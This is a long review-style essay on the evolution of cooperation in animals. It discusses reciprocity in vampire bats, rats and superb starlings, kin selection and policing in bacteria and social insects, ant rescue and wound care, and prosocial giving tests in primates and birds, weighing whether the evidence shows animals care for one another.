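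The first donation between strangers came after an average of 18 days in the small cages and 232 days in the large group. Bats also formed new relationships faster when they had no familiar companion to turn to. These results count against the idea that bats simply feed companions whose smell they like. If they did, they should have donated soon after meeting, and most often in the large group, where they had the widest choice.

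*Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted* (Carter, Ripperger and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tested whether first impressions predict later cooperation. For 26 pairs of strangers, behaviour in the first six hours did not clearly predict which pairs would groom or feed each other over the next ten months. In a separate group of 20 bats wearing proximity sensors, the time that strangers spent in contact on the first day explained no more than 3 per cent of the variation in later grooming. By contrast, keeping bats together in a small cage for a week raised grooming by 238 per cent. The samples are small, and first impressions may still have some effect, but the bats' relationships seem to depend much more on what happens after they meet.

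Schweinfurth and Call think that the bats reciprocate through an emotional bond. Their partnerships can last more than ten years, the bats don't match the amounts they give and receive, and their giving is linked to levels of oxytocin, a hormone often associated with attachment. The hormone is weak evidence by itself, since its effects vary with the individual and the situation. The long partnerships and the slow bonding through grooming are better evidence, because bats that responded only to the last encounter would not need either.

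Vampire bats are the best evidence in this dispute for the repeated-interaction view. Unrelated strangers spent months together, and some began to give each other food that could save a life. But vampire bat mothers also nurse and feed dependent young. Repeated interactions may have bonded adult strangers through a capacity that evolved for the family, which would fit Darwin's account just as well.

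### Norway rats

Rats repay help readily, apparently without becoming attached to one another. In the usual experiment, a rat pulls a stick to move a tray, which delivers an oat flake to a rat on the other side of a wire mesh. The two later swap places, so the second rat can feed the first.

*Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* (Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky, 2021) used this set-up to test the argument about memory. Each of 24 female rats met four unfamiliar partners, one a day. In one treatment the first three partners fed her and the fourth did not, and in the other only the fourth did. On the fifth day she could feed one of the four. A rat that could not remember which partners had fed her should have acted on her most recent experience. Instead, 21 of the 24 gave more to a partner that had fed them than to one that had not, whether they had met that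 partner one day earlier or four. The typical rat began pulling after 7 seconds for a partner that had fed her and after 107 seconds for one that had not.

Rats also gave more to partners that had given them more, with a correlation of 0.49. Schweinfurth and Call had reported two years earlier that rats don't match the amount they give to the amount they received, but this correlation suggests that some rats may keep rough track of it.

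These results fit poorly with the argument from impatience. If rats discounted returned favours as they do delayed food, they should want favours returned within seconds, yet these rats fed partners they had not seen for days. Perhaps they were responding to past help rather than looking ahead.

The experiment is better evidence of what rats can do than of what they usually do. All the rats had first practised taking turns with a cagemate over fourteen sessions. Kettler and colleagues also chose the keenest pullers as helpers and the least keen as non-helpers, so the rats may have been responding partly to some other difference between the two groups.

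Rats also pass help on. *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats* (Rutte and Taborsky, 2007) found that females pulled more for an unknown partner if other rats had recently helped them. This "help anyone" rule, which Taborsky and colleagues think may be widespread, requires no knowledge of the partner. But *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor* (Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky, 2012) found that when the tray was harder to pull, rats gave less help to partners that had not helped them.

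Animals can also return the favour of being rescued. In *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, Engelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2024) shut a rat in a tube beside a partner that could open the door. Once the rat was free, the two could pull in a tray of food together. On another occasion, the rat was in the tube beside a different partner, which could not open the door and pulled in food for itself. When the rat later met both partners at once, it made 48 per cent more joint pulls with its rescuer than with the other partner. In a separate test, rats worked no more with their sisters than with unrelated cagemates.

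This suggests why selection might favour freeing a trapped companion, but the experiment tested the rescued rat's preferences, so it doesn't show why the rescuer opened the door. The rescuer had also shared a meal with the rescued rat, so it is unclear what the rescued rat was repaying.

Schweinfurth and Call see no sign of a bond in this behaviour. Rats that had lived together for more than a year and a half still seemed to have formed no particular attachments, and rats respond to their last encounter with a partner rather than keeping a tally of many. The 2024 bat article reports that even the smell of a partner pulling the tray was enough to make a rat help, though the pulling brought that rat no food. Rats' reciprocity seems to follow a rule, though they may care about others in ways that these experiments don't test.

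### Superb starlings

Superb starlings in Kenya breed cooperatively, meaning birds other than the parents regularly help raise the young. Their groups contain relatives and many immigrants. For *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (2025), Earl, Carter and colleagues followed nine groups through 40 breeding seasons over 20 years and recorded 563 birds helping at 410 nests.

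Starlings helped relatives more, and helping was 76 per cent higher at a relatedness of 0.19 than at 0. Yet birds that had stayed in the group where they hatched gave more than half their help to non-relatives. Starlings can return such help because they often breed in one season and help in another. Earl and colleagues identified 528 pairs in which they could have seen a favour returned, and saw it in 142 (27 per cent). On average, 272 days passed between giving help and receiving it. After the researchers allowed for kinship, the rate of helping was 169 per cent higher in the reciprocating pairs than in the others.

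Immigrants accounted for this effect. Among males that had stayed at home, the team could not separate returned favours from kinship. Females that stayed at home never bred, so no one could repay them by helping at their nests, but they often helped non-relatives. Reciprocity therefore can't fully explain helping, even in this species.

The study strongly supports Carter's complaint about short-term tests. The preference for relatives was clear after 3 breeding seasons, but returned help took at least 27 to detect. Most field projects would have stopped long before that and recorded a society based on kinship. Webster, an ornithologist not involved in the study, suggested in All About Birds' *In Africa nesting Superb Starlings get help from family friends* that such complex arrangements may be more common than people realise.

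Pseudo-reciprocity is the main rival explanation. Starlings in larger groups survive better and raise more young, so a bird could gain by helping an unrelated breeder even if the breeder never helped it back. The breeder could later help at the first bird's nest for the same reason. The two birds would appear to be exchanging favours, even though each was helping because it benefits from a larger group.

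Earl and colleagues answer that birds that gained only from a larger group should spread their help around, whereas these starlings concentrated it on particular non-relatives far more than chance would predict. Mating doesn't explain the pattern either, because about half the reciprocating pairs were of the same sex. But the birds might have had lasting favourites for some other reason, as Hammerstein objected about the evidence from bats. The analysis also counted a pair as reciprocating if help went both ways at any time in the study, so it cannot show that receiving help made a bird more likely to give it.

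Earl and colleagues agree that only experiments can settle the question. They cite one in which researchers played recordings that made a particular dwarf mongoose seem to have spent more time on watch. Its companions groomed it more later that day. A similar experiment on starlings would have to run for months.

A gap of 272 days would be a long time to remember a single favour, so the starlings seem more likely to have a lasting preference for certain companions than to keep count of favours. It is hard to say whether that preference is affection or just a habit of visiting certain nests.

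### Friendship and bookkeeping

Attachment and strict repayment tend to interfere with each other. Carter describes an experiment on wild vervet monkeys in which one low-ranking female became able to open a food container for her whole group. The others immediately groomed her much more, relative to the grooming she gave. When a second female gained the same ability, the first one's advantage fell by about half. The amount of grooming the monkeys gave in return for food therefore depended on how many females could provide it.

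Brown capuchin monkeys with only one partner present shared more food if that partner had just shared with them. But when two partners were present, they favoured the one with which they had the closer relationship over the one that had recently been generous. People similarly tolerate an imbalance of favours with a friend that they would resent with a stranger.

The chimpanzee that always pulled for the same partner gave no evidence of reciprocity, because its help did not depend on what others had just done, but its behaviour is rather good evidence of a friendship. Experiments that look for prompt repayment will mostly find it between animals that are not attached to each other, so even a long list of successes would do little to connect the repeated-interaction view with care.

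Carter notes that people invest more or less in a friend as the friend's ability to reciprocate changes and as other possible friends come along. The emotions Trivers described would produce this slow adjustment without conscious calculation, and the same may be true in vampire bats. Carter and colleagues propose testing this by preventing one bat in a pair from returning help and seeing whether its partner gives less. The bond would look like a way of keeping track of favours if the partner soon stopped feeding that bat, but attachment would be the more likely explanation if the feeding continued for months while other bats offered a better return.

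## Can there be close cooperation without caring?

A vampire bat has a mammal's brain, so it may well be fond of the companions it feeds. But some of the closest cooperation in nature is between organisms that nobody would think are fond of each other. If relatedness or the threat of punishment explains their cooperation, then equally close cooperation between more intelligent animals is weaker evidence of caring than it seems.

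### Bacteria and slime moulds

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* needs iron, but most of the iron around it is in a form it can't absorb. It releases molecules called siderophores, which bind the iron and make it usable. Any nearby bacterium can take up the bound iron, including "cheats" that make no siderophores. Where iron is plentiful, cheats outgrow producers because they don't use resources to make the molecules. Where iron is scarce, a culture containing producers becomes denser than a culture of cheats alone, and cheats grow better beside producers than by themselves.

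Experimenters varied relatedness directly in these bacteria. They started with equal numbers of producers and cheats, spread over twelve tubes, and followed them for about 42 generations. In some populations a single clone founded each tube, so a producer's iron went only to other producers. In others two clones founded each tube, so a cheat could use a producer's iron. The experimenters also varied the competition between tubes. They either pooled all the tubes before picking the next round's founders, so that tubes that had grown well contributed more, or took the same number of founders from every tube.

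Producers did far better when each tube began with a single clone, as kin selection predicts. But they increased their share of the population in only one of the four combinations, single-clone tubes with pooling. If every tube contributes equally, a producer's help is wasted, because the relatives it helps can only displace each other. Living among relatives makes help more likely to reach them, but it also makes them the helper's main competitors. Hamilton's rule in its simplest form leaves out this competition.

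The same bacteria infect animals. Harrison, Browning and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation and virulence in acute Pseudomonas aeruginosa infections*, infected live insects with producers, cheats or a mixture. Producers killed the insects fastest, cheats most slowly, and mixtures at an intermediate rate. Cheats did better in mixed infections than alone, while producers did worse. The bacteria therefore benefited from cooperating, but their cooperation harmed the insect.

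Besides high relatedness, links between genes can keep cheats out. In *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia* (2019), Sathe, Mathew and colleagues studied a species in which the genes for making a siderophore are tied to the genes for taking it up. A mutant that stops making the molecule also loses much of its ability to use it, so it can't live off its neighbours.

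The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* goes further than sharing iron. It lives as separate cells until food runs out, when thousands of them crawl together. About a fifth then die to form a stalk, and the rest become spores, which the stalk holds up so that they can spread. A strain that contributes few cells to the stalk can exploit another strain in the same cluster, but not if all the cells are clones. The stalk cells are fully altruistic in the biological sense, yet they have no nervous system with which to feel anything.

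### Sterile workers and eaten eggs

In eusocial species, such as ants, honeybees and some wasps, most females work for the colony and leave breeding to a queen. Close relatedness probably helped this way of life begin. If a queen mates with one male for life, her daughters are on average as closely related to her other offspring as to their own (1/2 in each case). A daughter therefore passes on more copies of her genes by staying to help if she adds more siblings than the offspring she gives up. If the queen mates with several males, many of the siblings are half-siblings, so helping must add considerably more of them to be worthwhile.

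Hughes and colleagues (2008) tested this history in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*. They mapped the mating habits of 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants onto a family tree to infer how their ancestors mated. In all eight lineages they could examine, females mated with a single male when eusociality arose. High rates of multiple mating appeared only in lineages whose workers had lost the ability to mate, and so could no longer leave and become queens.

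The biologist E. O. Wilson, who thought close relatedness was a result of eusociality and not its cause, objected that the study left out many lineages that never became eusocial, according to Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* (2015) develops this objection by arguing that if nearly all the ancestral females in this group of insects mated once, it is unsurprising to find single mating at the root of eight eusocial lineages. The same method would also appear to show that eusociality requires the group's unusual genetics, in which males hatch from unfertilised eggs.

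This is a good objection to relying on the count of eight. In *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, Boomsma (2025) defends the importance of single mating, but he also says nobody has documented multiple mating as more than "a fringe phenomenon" in several major groups of bees and wasps, which if anything helps the critics. The objection is weaker against the other finding, that frequent multiple mating evolved only after workers could no longer go back to breeding alone.

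Theoretical work mostly supports a role for relatedness too. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, revisited a model in which single mating had no consistent effect on worker sterility. After allowing for genes with intermediate effects and a wider range of life histories, they concluded that single mating does promote worker sterility. In the model in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025), eusociality could evolve even if queens mated two or three times, provided that colonies grew fast enough. At the growth rate measured in a living species of paper wasp, it could evolve only with single mating.

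Relatedness alone can't explain how selfless honeybee workers are today. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so her workers are related to each other by only about 0.3. The workers can still lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into sons. *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008) calculates how many workers should lay if no other bee interferes. A worker that lays gains by replacing another male in the colony with her own son, but the colony loses her labour. In a large colony, the gain and loss balance when the share of workers laying eggs is (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the relatedness among workers. This gives 14 per cent for sisters with one father (r = 0.75) and 54 per cent for honeybees, but fewer than one honeybee worker in a thousand actually lays.

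The number is so low because workers destroy one another's eggs, a behaviour biologists call policing. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates destroyed worker-laid eggs more effectively. If a honeybee colony loses its queen, the policing stops and about 40 per cent of the workers begin to lay. Across species, queenless workers are more restrained where they are more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In colonies with a queen, the pattern is reversed.

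Honeybee workers also exert control through food, which determines whether a female larva becomes a queen or a worker. Ratnieks and Wenseleers estimate that about half of these larvae would become queens if they could choose, but workers feed nearly all of them too little, so only 0.01 per cent do. *Melipona* stingless bees raise queens and workers in identical closed cells, so workers can't control larvae this way. Up to 20 per cent of the females become queens, and the workers promptly kill the surplus.

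Some worker insects police their colony by eating their nephews, the sons of other workers. Relatedness partly explains this. When a queen has mated with several males, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Across 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, workers' sons made up on average 0.14 per cent of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent where they were more closely related to each other's. But Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, argue that biologists had neglected a simpler benefit of policing, which is that it limits the productivity a colony loses when workers are busy laying eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers agree that relatedness leaves much unexplained, since policing also occurs where queens mate only once.

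Honeybees may be a counterexample to the view that kindness evolves in animals that live among relatives, have helpless young and raise them together. They meet all three conditions, so if they don't care about the larvae they feed, those conditions are not enough to produce care. Perhaps the missing condition is a lasting tie to particular young. Many mammal mothers have to recognise their own offspring and keep returning to them, while a worker bee can feed whichever larva is in front of her.

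### Trade between species

Insect colonies are mostly families, so they can't show whether repeated dealings lead unrelated partners to care about each other. Partnerships between species are a better test. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off larger reef fish, but it can also cheat by eating their mucus or flesh. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe three ways in which the larger fish, its clients, discourage cheating: they avoid cleaners they have seen cheating, switch to other cleaners, and chase a cleaner that has cheated them. After a chase, the cleaner takes less mucus.

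Plants can impose similar penalties without a brain, as soybeans do on root bacteria that stop supplying them with nitrogen. Plants and root fungi both seem to regulate the trade between them, which Schweinfurth and Call gave as an example of hard-wired reciprocity. In 2011 the biologist Toby Kiers and colleagues reported that plants sent more sugar to the fungi that supplied more phosphorus, and that fungi sent more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more sugar.

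These partnerships show that long, mutually beneficial cooperation doesn't require sympathy. Plants and fungi are a poor test of the repeated-interaction view, because they couldn't develop sympathy however long they cooperated. Cleaner fish are a fairer test. They treat their clients well at least partly because the clients can leave or retaliate, which is what we would expect if cleaners cared only about their next meal.

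Still, punishment is not evidence that care is absent. Ratnieks and Wenseleers mention a comparison of 15 small-scale human societies, in which people cooperated more where they punished uncooperative individuals more. People in those societies presumably also loved their friends. But because enforcement can explain the cooperation without care, any case for care has to rest on other evidence, such as help for a partner that can no longer reciprocate.

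### Ants that rescue and treat the injured

Ants are a harder test because some of their behaviour would look like compassion in a mammal. *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* (2026) counts 25 ant species known to rescue nestmates, and holds that the behaviour evolved independently where predators or collapsing sand make injury and entrapment likely.

In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives* (2009), Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues tied a victim to filter paper with nylon thread and half buried it in sand near five ants from one colony. The victim was an active nestmate, a nestmate chilled until it stopped moving, an ant from another colony, an ant of another species, or a young cricket. A sixth condition used the paper and thread with no victim. Each condition had nine trials of seven minutes.

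The ants tried to rescue the active nestmate in all nine trials and in none of the other 45. They dug, carried sand away, pulled at the victim's legs (but never its delicate antennae) and bit the nylon thread. They threatened the cricket and the foreign ants, sometimes spraying them with acid, and ignored the chilled nestmate and the empty snare. Only one to three of the five ants in a group took part in a rescue. *Division of Labor Regulates Precision Rescue Behavior in Sand-Dwelling Cataglyphis cursor Ants* (Nowbahari, Hollis and Durand, 2012) reports a later experiment in which foragers, which work outside the nest, gave and received the most help.

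The African ant *Megaponera analis* carries its wounded home. It raids termites in columns of several hundred, and termite soldiers bite off the ants' legs or clamp on to their bodies. Frank, Schmitt and colleagues (2017), in *Saving the injured*, watched 53 raids and found that the ants typically carried back about three casualties per raid. When the researchers made 60 casualties walk home alone, 32 per cent died, mostly killed by spiders. Of the healthy ants made to walk alone, 10 per cent died. Nearly all the rescued ants joined later raids, some within the hour.

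Back in the nest, workers hold an injured limb in place and lick the wound for up to four minutes at a time. In *Wound treatment and selective help in a termite-hunting ant*, Frank, Wehrhahn and Linsenmair (2018) cut two legs off healthy ants and kept some of them away from their nestmates. In *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society*, Frank, Kesner and colleagues (2023) infected wounds with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the same bacterium that shares its iron. In both experiments, far fewer injured ants died when they were with nestmates.

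| Danger to the injured ant | Deaths without help | Deaths with help |
|---|---|---|
| Journey home from a raid | 32% | Close to 0 |
| Open wound, first 24 hours | 80% | 10% |
| Infected wound, first 36 hours | 93% | 8% |

Workers treat infected wounds differently from clean ones. They sometimes add secretions from a gland at the back of the thorax. The 2023 team found 112 chemical compounds and 41 proteins in these secretions, about half of them with antimicrobial or wound-healing properties. Ten to twelve hours after an injury, infected ants received the secretions more often than ants with clean wounds. By then, infected ants also had a different waxy scent on their bodies, which probably lets workers tell the two apart. When the researchers plugged the glands of every ant in small groups, all the infected ants died within 36 hours, compared with a third in groups with working glands.

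*Feeding ecology and behavioral adaptations shape injury patterns in central European ants* (2026) notes that carpenter ants also perform amputations. In experiments on Florida carpenter ants that Frank and others published in 2024, nestmates bit off the whole leg if the wound was on the thigh, but only cleaned wounds lower down. With this care, survival rose from under 40 per cent to over 90 for infected thigh wounds, and from about 15 per cent to 75 for infected lower-leg wounds. When the experimenters amputated legs with infected lower wounds, survival did not improve, probably because bacteria from there spread through the body before an amputation can be finished. The ants' choice was therefore medically sound, but selection could have linked each response to the site of the wound without the ants understanding why it works.

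### What the rescuers respond to

Frank told reporters in Cyprus Mail's *Ants march into battle and rescue their wounded comrades* that the ants don't help "out of the goodness of their hearts", because the colony clearly benefits. Rescue does benefit the colony, and his team's model implies that it allows a colony to be 28.7 per cent larger than it otherwise would be. But an evolutionary benefit doesn't settle what motivates the ants, so it is a poor reason for denying that they care.

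Frank's chemical evidence is much better. An injured *Megaponera* releases two sulphur compounds from a gland in its head. When the 2017 team put the gland's contents on healthy ants, nestmates carried them home. One of the two compounds was enough to make ants rescue a dead nestmate that the researchers had frozen. The smell led ants to help nestmates that didn't need help or could no longer benefit from it. On the way out to a raid, the column walked past ants that the researchers had injured, but on the way back it carried ants with the same injuries.

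The snare experiment tested the opposite case. A chilled ant tied down in the sand was still trapped but couldn't signal, and no nestmate helped it. Together, the two experiments suggest that rescuers respond to a signal rather than to the need itself. The signal differs between species. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* (2021), a review of ant rescue, describes leafcutter ants that dig towards the sound of buried nestmates, harvester ants that respond to scent, and fire ants that respond mainly to carbon dioxide. *Increased Risk Proneness or Social Withdrawal?* cites experiments in which secretions from the gland that *Megaponera* uses played no part in the rescue of trapped *Formica cinerea*.

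Even the apparent triage on the battlefield needs no judgement by the rescuers. *Megaponera* columns leave fatally injured ants behind, which looks like a cold decision about who is worth saving. In the 2018 experiments, nestmates carried home 45 per cent of ants that had lost two legs, but only one in 20 of those that had lost five. They inspected the badly injured ants for longer and often tried to lift them. A lightly injured ant tucks itself into the pose of a pupa, which makes it easy to carry, while the badly injured ones flailed and spun until their helpers gave up. Ants with five crushed legs still attached were also rarely carried home, so the rescuers were not counting legs. (Lightly injured ants, for their part, stumbled along slowly near nestmates and then sped up once the column had passed without taking them.)

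An ant's signal can even lead its nestmates to kill it. Erika Dawson, Sylvia Cremer and colleagues reported in 2025 that worker pupae of the ant *Lasius neglectus* with a fatal fungal infection change their scent when adult workers are nearby. The adults tear open the cocoon, bite the pupa and douse it with acid, which kills both the pupa and the fungus before the infection can spread. Queen pupae, which were better at containing the infection, didn't give the signal. Killing the dying pupa protects the colony, as does treating the wounded raider.

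Nowbahari and colleagues accept that a chemical call might set off digging and leg-pulling, but find it hard to see how it could guide an ant's jaws to a nylon thread. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?* (2024) contends that many experiments point the same way and that reviews of insect intelligence have wrongly overlooked them. Targeting the thread does seem to require more than a reflex, but an ant that followed the rule "near a calling nestmate, attack whatever is attached to it and isn't ant" would do the same. Even if the rescuers understand what is holding the victim, that shows skill at solving a problem and leaves open why they want it solved.

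The chilled ant is also less decisive than it first appears. Ants sense the world largely by smell and touch, so a cold, silent nestmate may seem dead to them. All animals rely on cues. People walk past someone in trouble if they see no sign of it, and a recording of a crying baby can fool a parent. But it does count against the ants that they kept to the cue when other information was available. They felt nestmates with their antennae and still carried them off, even when the nestmates were perfectly healthy or frozen solid.

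### Could an insect feel for another?

Insects could have feelings even if compassion doesn't explain why ants rescue each other. TheScienceBreaker's summary of the *Megaponera* research attributes the rescues to mechanisms that "have nothing to do with empathy", namely chemical communication. That contrast is too hasty, because a chemical could work by making the rescuer feel alarmed or drawn to the victim, just as a baby's cry affects its parents partly through feeling. Knowing what triggers the behaviour tells us very little about what the animal feels, if anything.

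The best evidence of insect emotion comes from bumblebees. In experiments published in 2016, bees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar solution were quicker to approach a colour halfway between one they associated with sugar and one they associated with water. Researchers use the same kind of test on rats and people, in whom a good mood makes ambiguous things look more promising. A drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, removed the effect in the bees. Experiments published in 2025 found that the state can spread. Bees that had met a companion in this state also became more ready to approach ambiguous colours.

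Emotional contagion may be one of the building blocks of empathy, so this is a striking result in an insect. But it is far from kindness. A bee can catch another's good mood without wanting the other to be happy, and these experiments gave the bees no chance to help. We also can't be certain that bees feel the mood, because a reward could make a bee more willing to take risks without giving it any experience of pleasure.

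The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than either Frank's or that of an admirer of ants. Known triggers, combined with close relatedness, explain most of what rescuing ants do, including the mistakes that experimenters have induced. Care for the victim would add little to the explanation, so ant rescue is unlikely to be evidence of care. This leaves open whether insects have feelings, or whether any insect has a rudimentary concern for another. To test for such concern, researchers would have to teach an insect that an arbitrary cue, never before connected with rescue, meant a nestmate was in trouble. They would then see whether the insect gave up food to help when no alarm scent was in the air.

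## Which species help unprompted, and why those?

An ant digs for a nestmate that gives off the right signal and ignores one that has stopped signaling. Help given without a signal is harder to explain as a response to a trigger, so it is somewhat better evidence that one animal takes an interest in how another fares. Some monkeys and birds will bring food within a companion's reach even when nobody has begged for it and they can't have any themselves. Chimpanzees and bonobos, which may spend decades with the same companions, rarely do so in the same test. The best-known explanation is the cooperative breeding hypothesis, which holds that unprompted giving evolves where animals other than the mother regularly help to rear the young. An animal that looks after another's infant has to look for chances to help rather than wait for a request.

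### Two tests and their pitfalls

In the prosocial choice task, an animal picks between two options that give it the same reward, one of which also feeds a partner. In control trials, the partner is absent or a panel keeps it from the food. An animal that wants its partner to eat should choose the generous option more often when the partner can benefit. Without this comparison, the results are weak evidence of that motive, because an animal may be drawn to the side with more food or have a favourite handle. *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality* (Brucks, Dam and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments in which keas and African grey parrots preferred the generous option, but chose it even when it did nothing for the partner.

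The group service task is simpler and takes place in the animal's ordinary group. Food sits on a board outside the cage. One animal can pull the board in by a handle, but it can't reach the food from there, and the board slides away as soon as it lets go. The others can eat only while it keeps holding. Birds do this by sitting on a perch attached to a seesaw. In one set of control sessions, the experimenter goes through the motions without putting out food, to test whether the animals pull for fun. In another, a barrier blocks access to the food, to test whether they pull just because they see it. Every few trials, the experimenter puts food within the puller's reach to check that the puller is still interested. Researchers usually count only the last two of five sessions, because by then the animals have had plenty of chances to learn that pulling gets them nothing.

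An animal can fail either test for reasons other than indifference. In the choice task it must keep track of three portions of food, and Judith Burkart and a colleague reported in 2013 that preschool children failed one version because it demanded too much attention. In a group, a timid animal may avoid the apparatus, a dominant one may guard the food, and a quick helper may leave the others no chance to help. An animal can also pass without caring, if it can't resist pulling when it sees food or a companion pesters it into helping.

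In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) gave both tests to a zoo group of thirteen bonobos. Seven qualified for the choice task by taking the option with two rewards when they could reach both. They then chose the generous option in 53 per cent of trials when a companion could eat and in 49 per cent when a panel blocked the food, a difference well within chance. In the group service task, grapes reached another bonobo in only 8 of 350 trials, and three youngsters aged five to seven made all eight deliveries. Some adults pulled the handle but let go before anyone could take the grape. The team could not run the control with blocked food, so even the youngsters may have acted only because the grapes attracted them.

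Chimpanzees had done no better in the original choice task. Joan Silk and colleagues reported in 2005 that chimpanzees were indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members. According to Verspeek and colleagues, the chimpanzees' choices were affected by where the extra food was, but not by whether a companion could eat it. Wild bonobos do share food, but usually by letting others take some from a supply too large to finish, and a bonobo that tolerates this may still never think of offering any.

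### Shared infant care in primates

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, ran the group service task with 24 groups of 15 primate species, from lemurs to kindergarten children in Zurich. Lion tamarins, small South American monkeys that share the work of raising infants, delivered the food in almost every trial of their last session, while chimpanzees did so in 12 per cent. Of the several features the team tested, the best predictor of a species' giving was how much care infants get from anyone other than their mother. The table shows the gap between this predictor and each of the others. By a common rule of thumb, a gap of more than 10 points leaves a predictor with almost no support.

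| Predictor | Gap, without humans | Gap, with humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair bonds** | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| **Social tolerance** | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| **Brain size** | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| **Bonds between females** | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| **Cooperative hunting** | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| **Bonds between males** | 23.8 | 29.4 |

The children gave about as much as expected from the amount of help human mothers receive, based on the trend in the other primates. Among those primates, larger-brained species gave less, if anything, so unprompted giving does not simply come with intelligence.

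Male chimpanzees fed each other no more than chance would predict, which counts against the idea that bonds between males explain giving. Marmoset breeding pairs fed each other less than chance would predict. When the researchers removed the breeding female from the lion tamarin group, the others still delivered food in 90 per cent of trials.

A sample of fifteen species is still limited evidence, though. Eleven of them were represented by a single group, and groups of one species can differ. *Do goats exhibit prosocial motivation?* (Pahl, Rault and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a chimpanzee could press a button to run a juice fountain for the others. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues, who devised the test, concluded in 2021 that chimpanzees behave prosocially, but more in some groups than in others. A more serious problem is that the only cooperative breeders in the 2014 sample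 were humans and three species of callitrichid, the family of marmosets and tamarins. Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016), in *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, point out that callitrichids and humans might each have become generous for some reason other than cooperative breeding. Burkart's team allowed statistically for shared ancestry, but that correction could not add to the two origins of cooperative breeding in the sample.

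Differences among marmosets offer some further support. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, analysed 49 common marmosets in 11 family groups. Groups with more adult female helpers gave less, while male helpers gave more if they had more experience of rearing infants. This fits how marmosets breed. A female helper that tries to breed competes with the dominant female for the family's help, and the dominant female may attack her or kill her infants. A male helper can father young in another group without threatening anyone in his own. Generosity in marmosets may therefore depend on an animal's stake in the group's shared infant care, although with so few groups the pattern could also come from age or breeding plans.

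*Marmoset prosociality is intentional* (Burkart and van Schaik, 2020) presents several signs that marmosets mean to feed each other. A marmoset holds the board in place just until another takes the food. It pulls more when its companions can get to the feeding place than when a barrier shuts them out. If a marmoset pulls food within a partner's reach and the partner doesn't take it, the marmoset looks round at the partner, apparently expecting something to happen. Adults also share more with youngsters when the food is new to them or hard for them to get, and they share more when alone with a youngster than when others are watching. An animal that gave only to impress the group or avoid punishment should share more when watched.

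A fixed feeding habit is unlikely to explain these observations, since pulling a board is nothing like offering food by mouth. A marmoset seems to want another animal to eat. It could want this without caring whether the other is better off, much as a child may enjoy feeding ducks that are already full. But its attention to what the young can't get for themselves suggests some response to need as well.

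### Magpies, parrots, goats and meerkats

If shared care produces unprompted giving, it should do so in other lineages too. Azure-winged magpies breed cooperatively, and Horn and colleagues gave the group service task to two groups of them, nine birds in all. In the last two sessions, one group delivered food in 98 per cent of trials and the other in 96 per cent. A companion was already waiting at the food in only four of those 97 deliveries. The birds gradually stopped landing on the perch that delivered the food when there was no food or when a net covered the food.

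Most of the giving came from five birds, and with so few animals the difference between test and control was not quite statistically significant. Critics of the primate experiments had also objected that the blocked control always came last, when the animals might have lost interest. The team therefore repeated the test and the empty control months later. The magpies again delivered food in more than 90 per cent of trials, and this time the difference was significant.

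*Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to eight species of the crow family. Brucks and colleagues then tested four distantly related parrot species. The table combines the two studies and shows the share of food delivered in the last two sessions for each group. The corvid figures count only food delivered by birds that clearly distinguished the test from both controls.

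| Species | Cooperative breeder? | Nesting | Food delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Azure-winged magpie** | Yes | Colonial | 98%, 64% |
| **Eclectus parrot** | Yes | Territorial | 98% |
| **Carrion crow** | Yes | Territorial | 57% |
| **Blue-headed macaw** | No | Territorial | 94% |
| **Galah** | No | Colonial | 78% |
| **New Caledonian crow** | Not known | Territorial | 70%, 0% |
| **Eurasian jackdaw** | No | Colonial | 33% |
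| **African grey parrot** | No | Territorial | 25% |
| **Common raven** | No | Territorial | 21% |
| **Large-billed crow** | No | Territorial | 16% |
| **Rook** | No | Colonial | 2% |
| **Siberian jay** | No | Territorial | 0%, 0% |

All three cooperative breeders delivered more than half the food, as the hypothesis predicts. But some of the other species did just as well, so shared care can't be the only explanation for high scores. In the group of New Caledonian crows that gave food, one juvenile supplied 95 per cent of it, although nobody has seen young birds of this species feed others in the wild. Some low scores may be misleading, because only three of the twelve rooks got used to the apparatus and the Siberian jays were the only birds tested in the wild.

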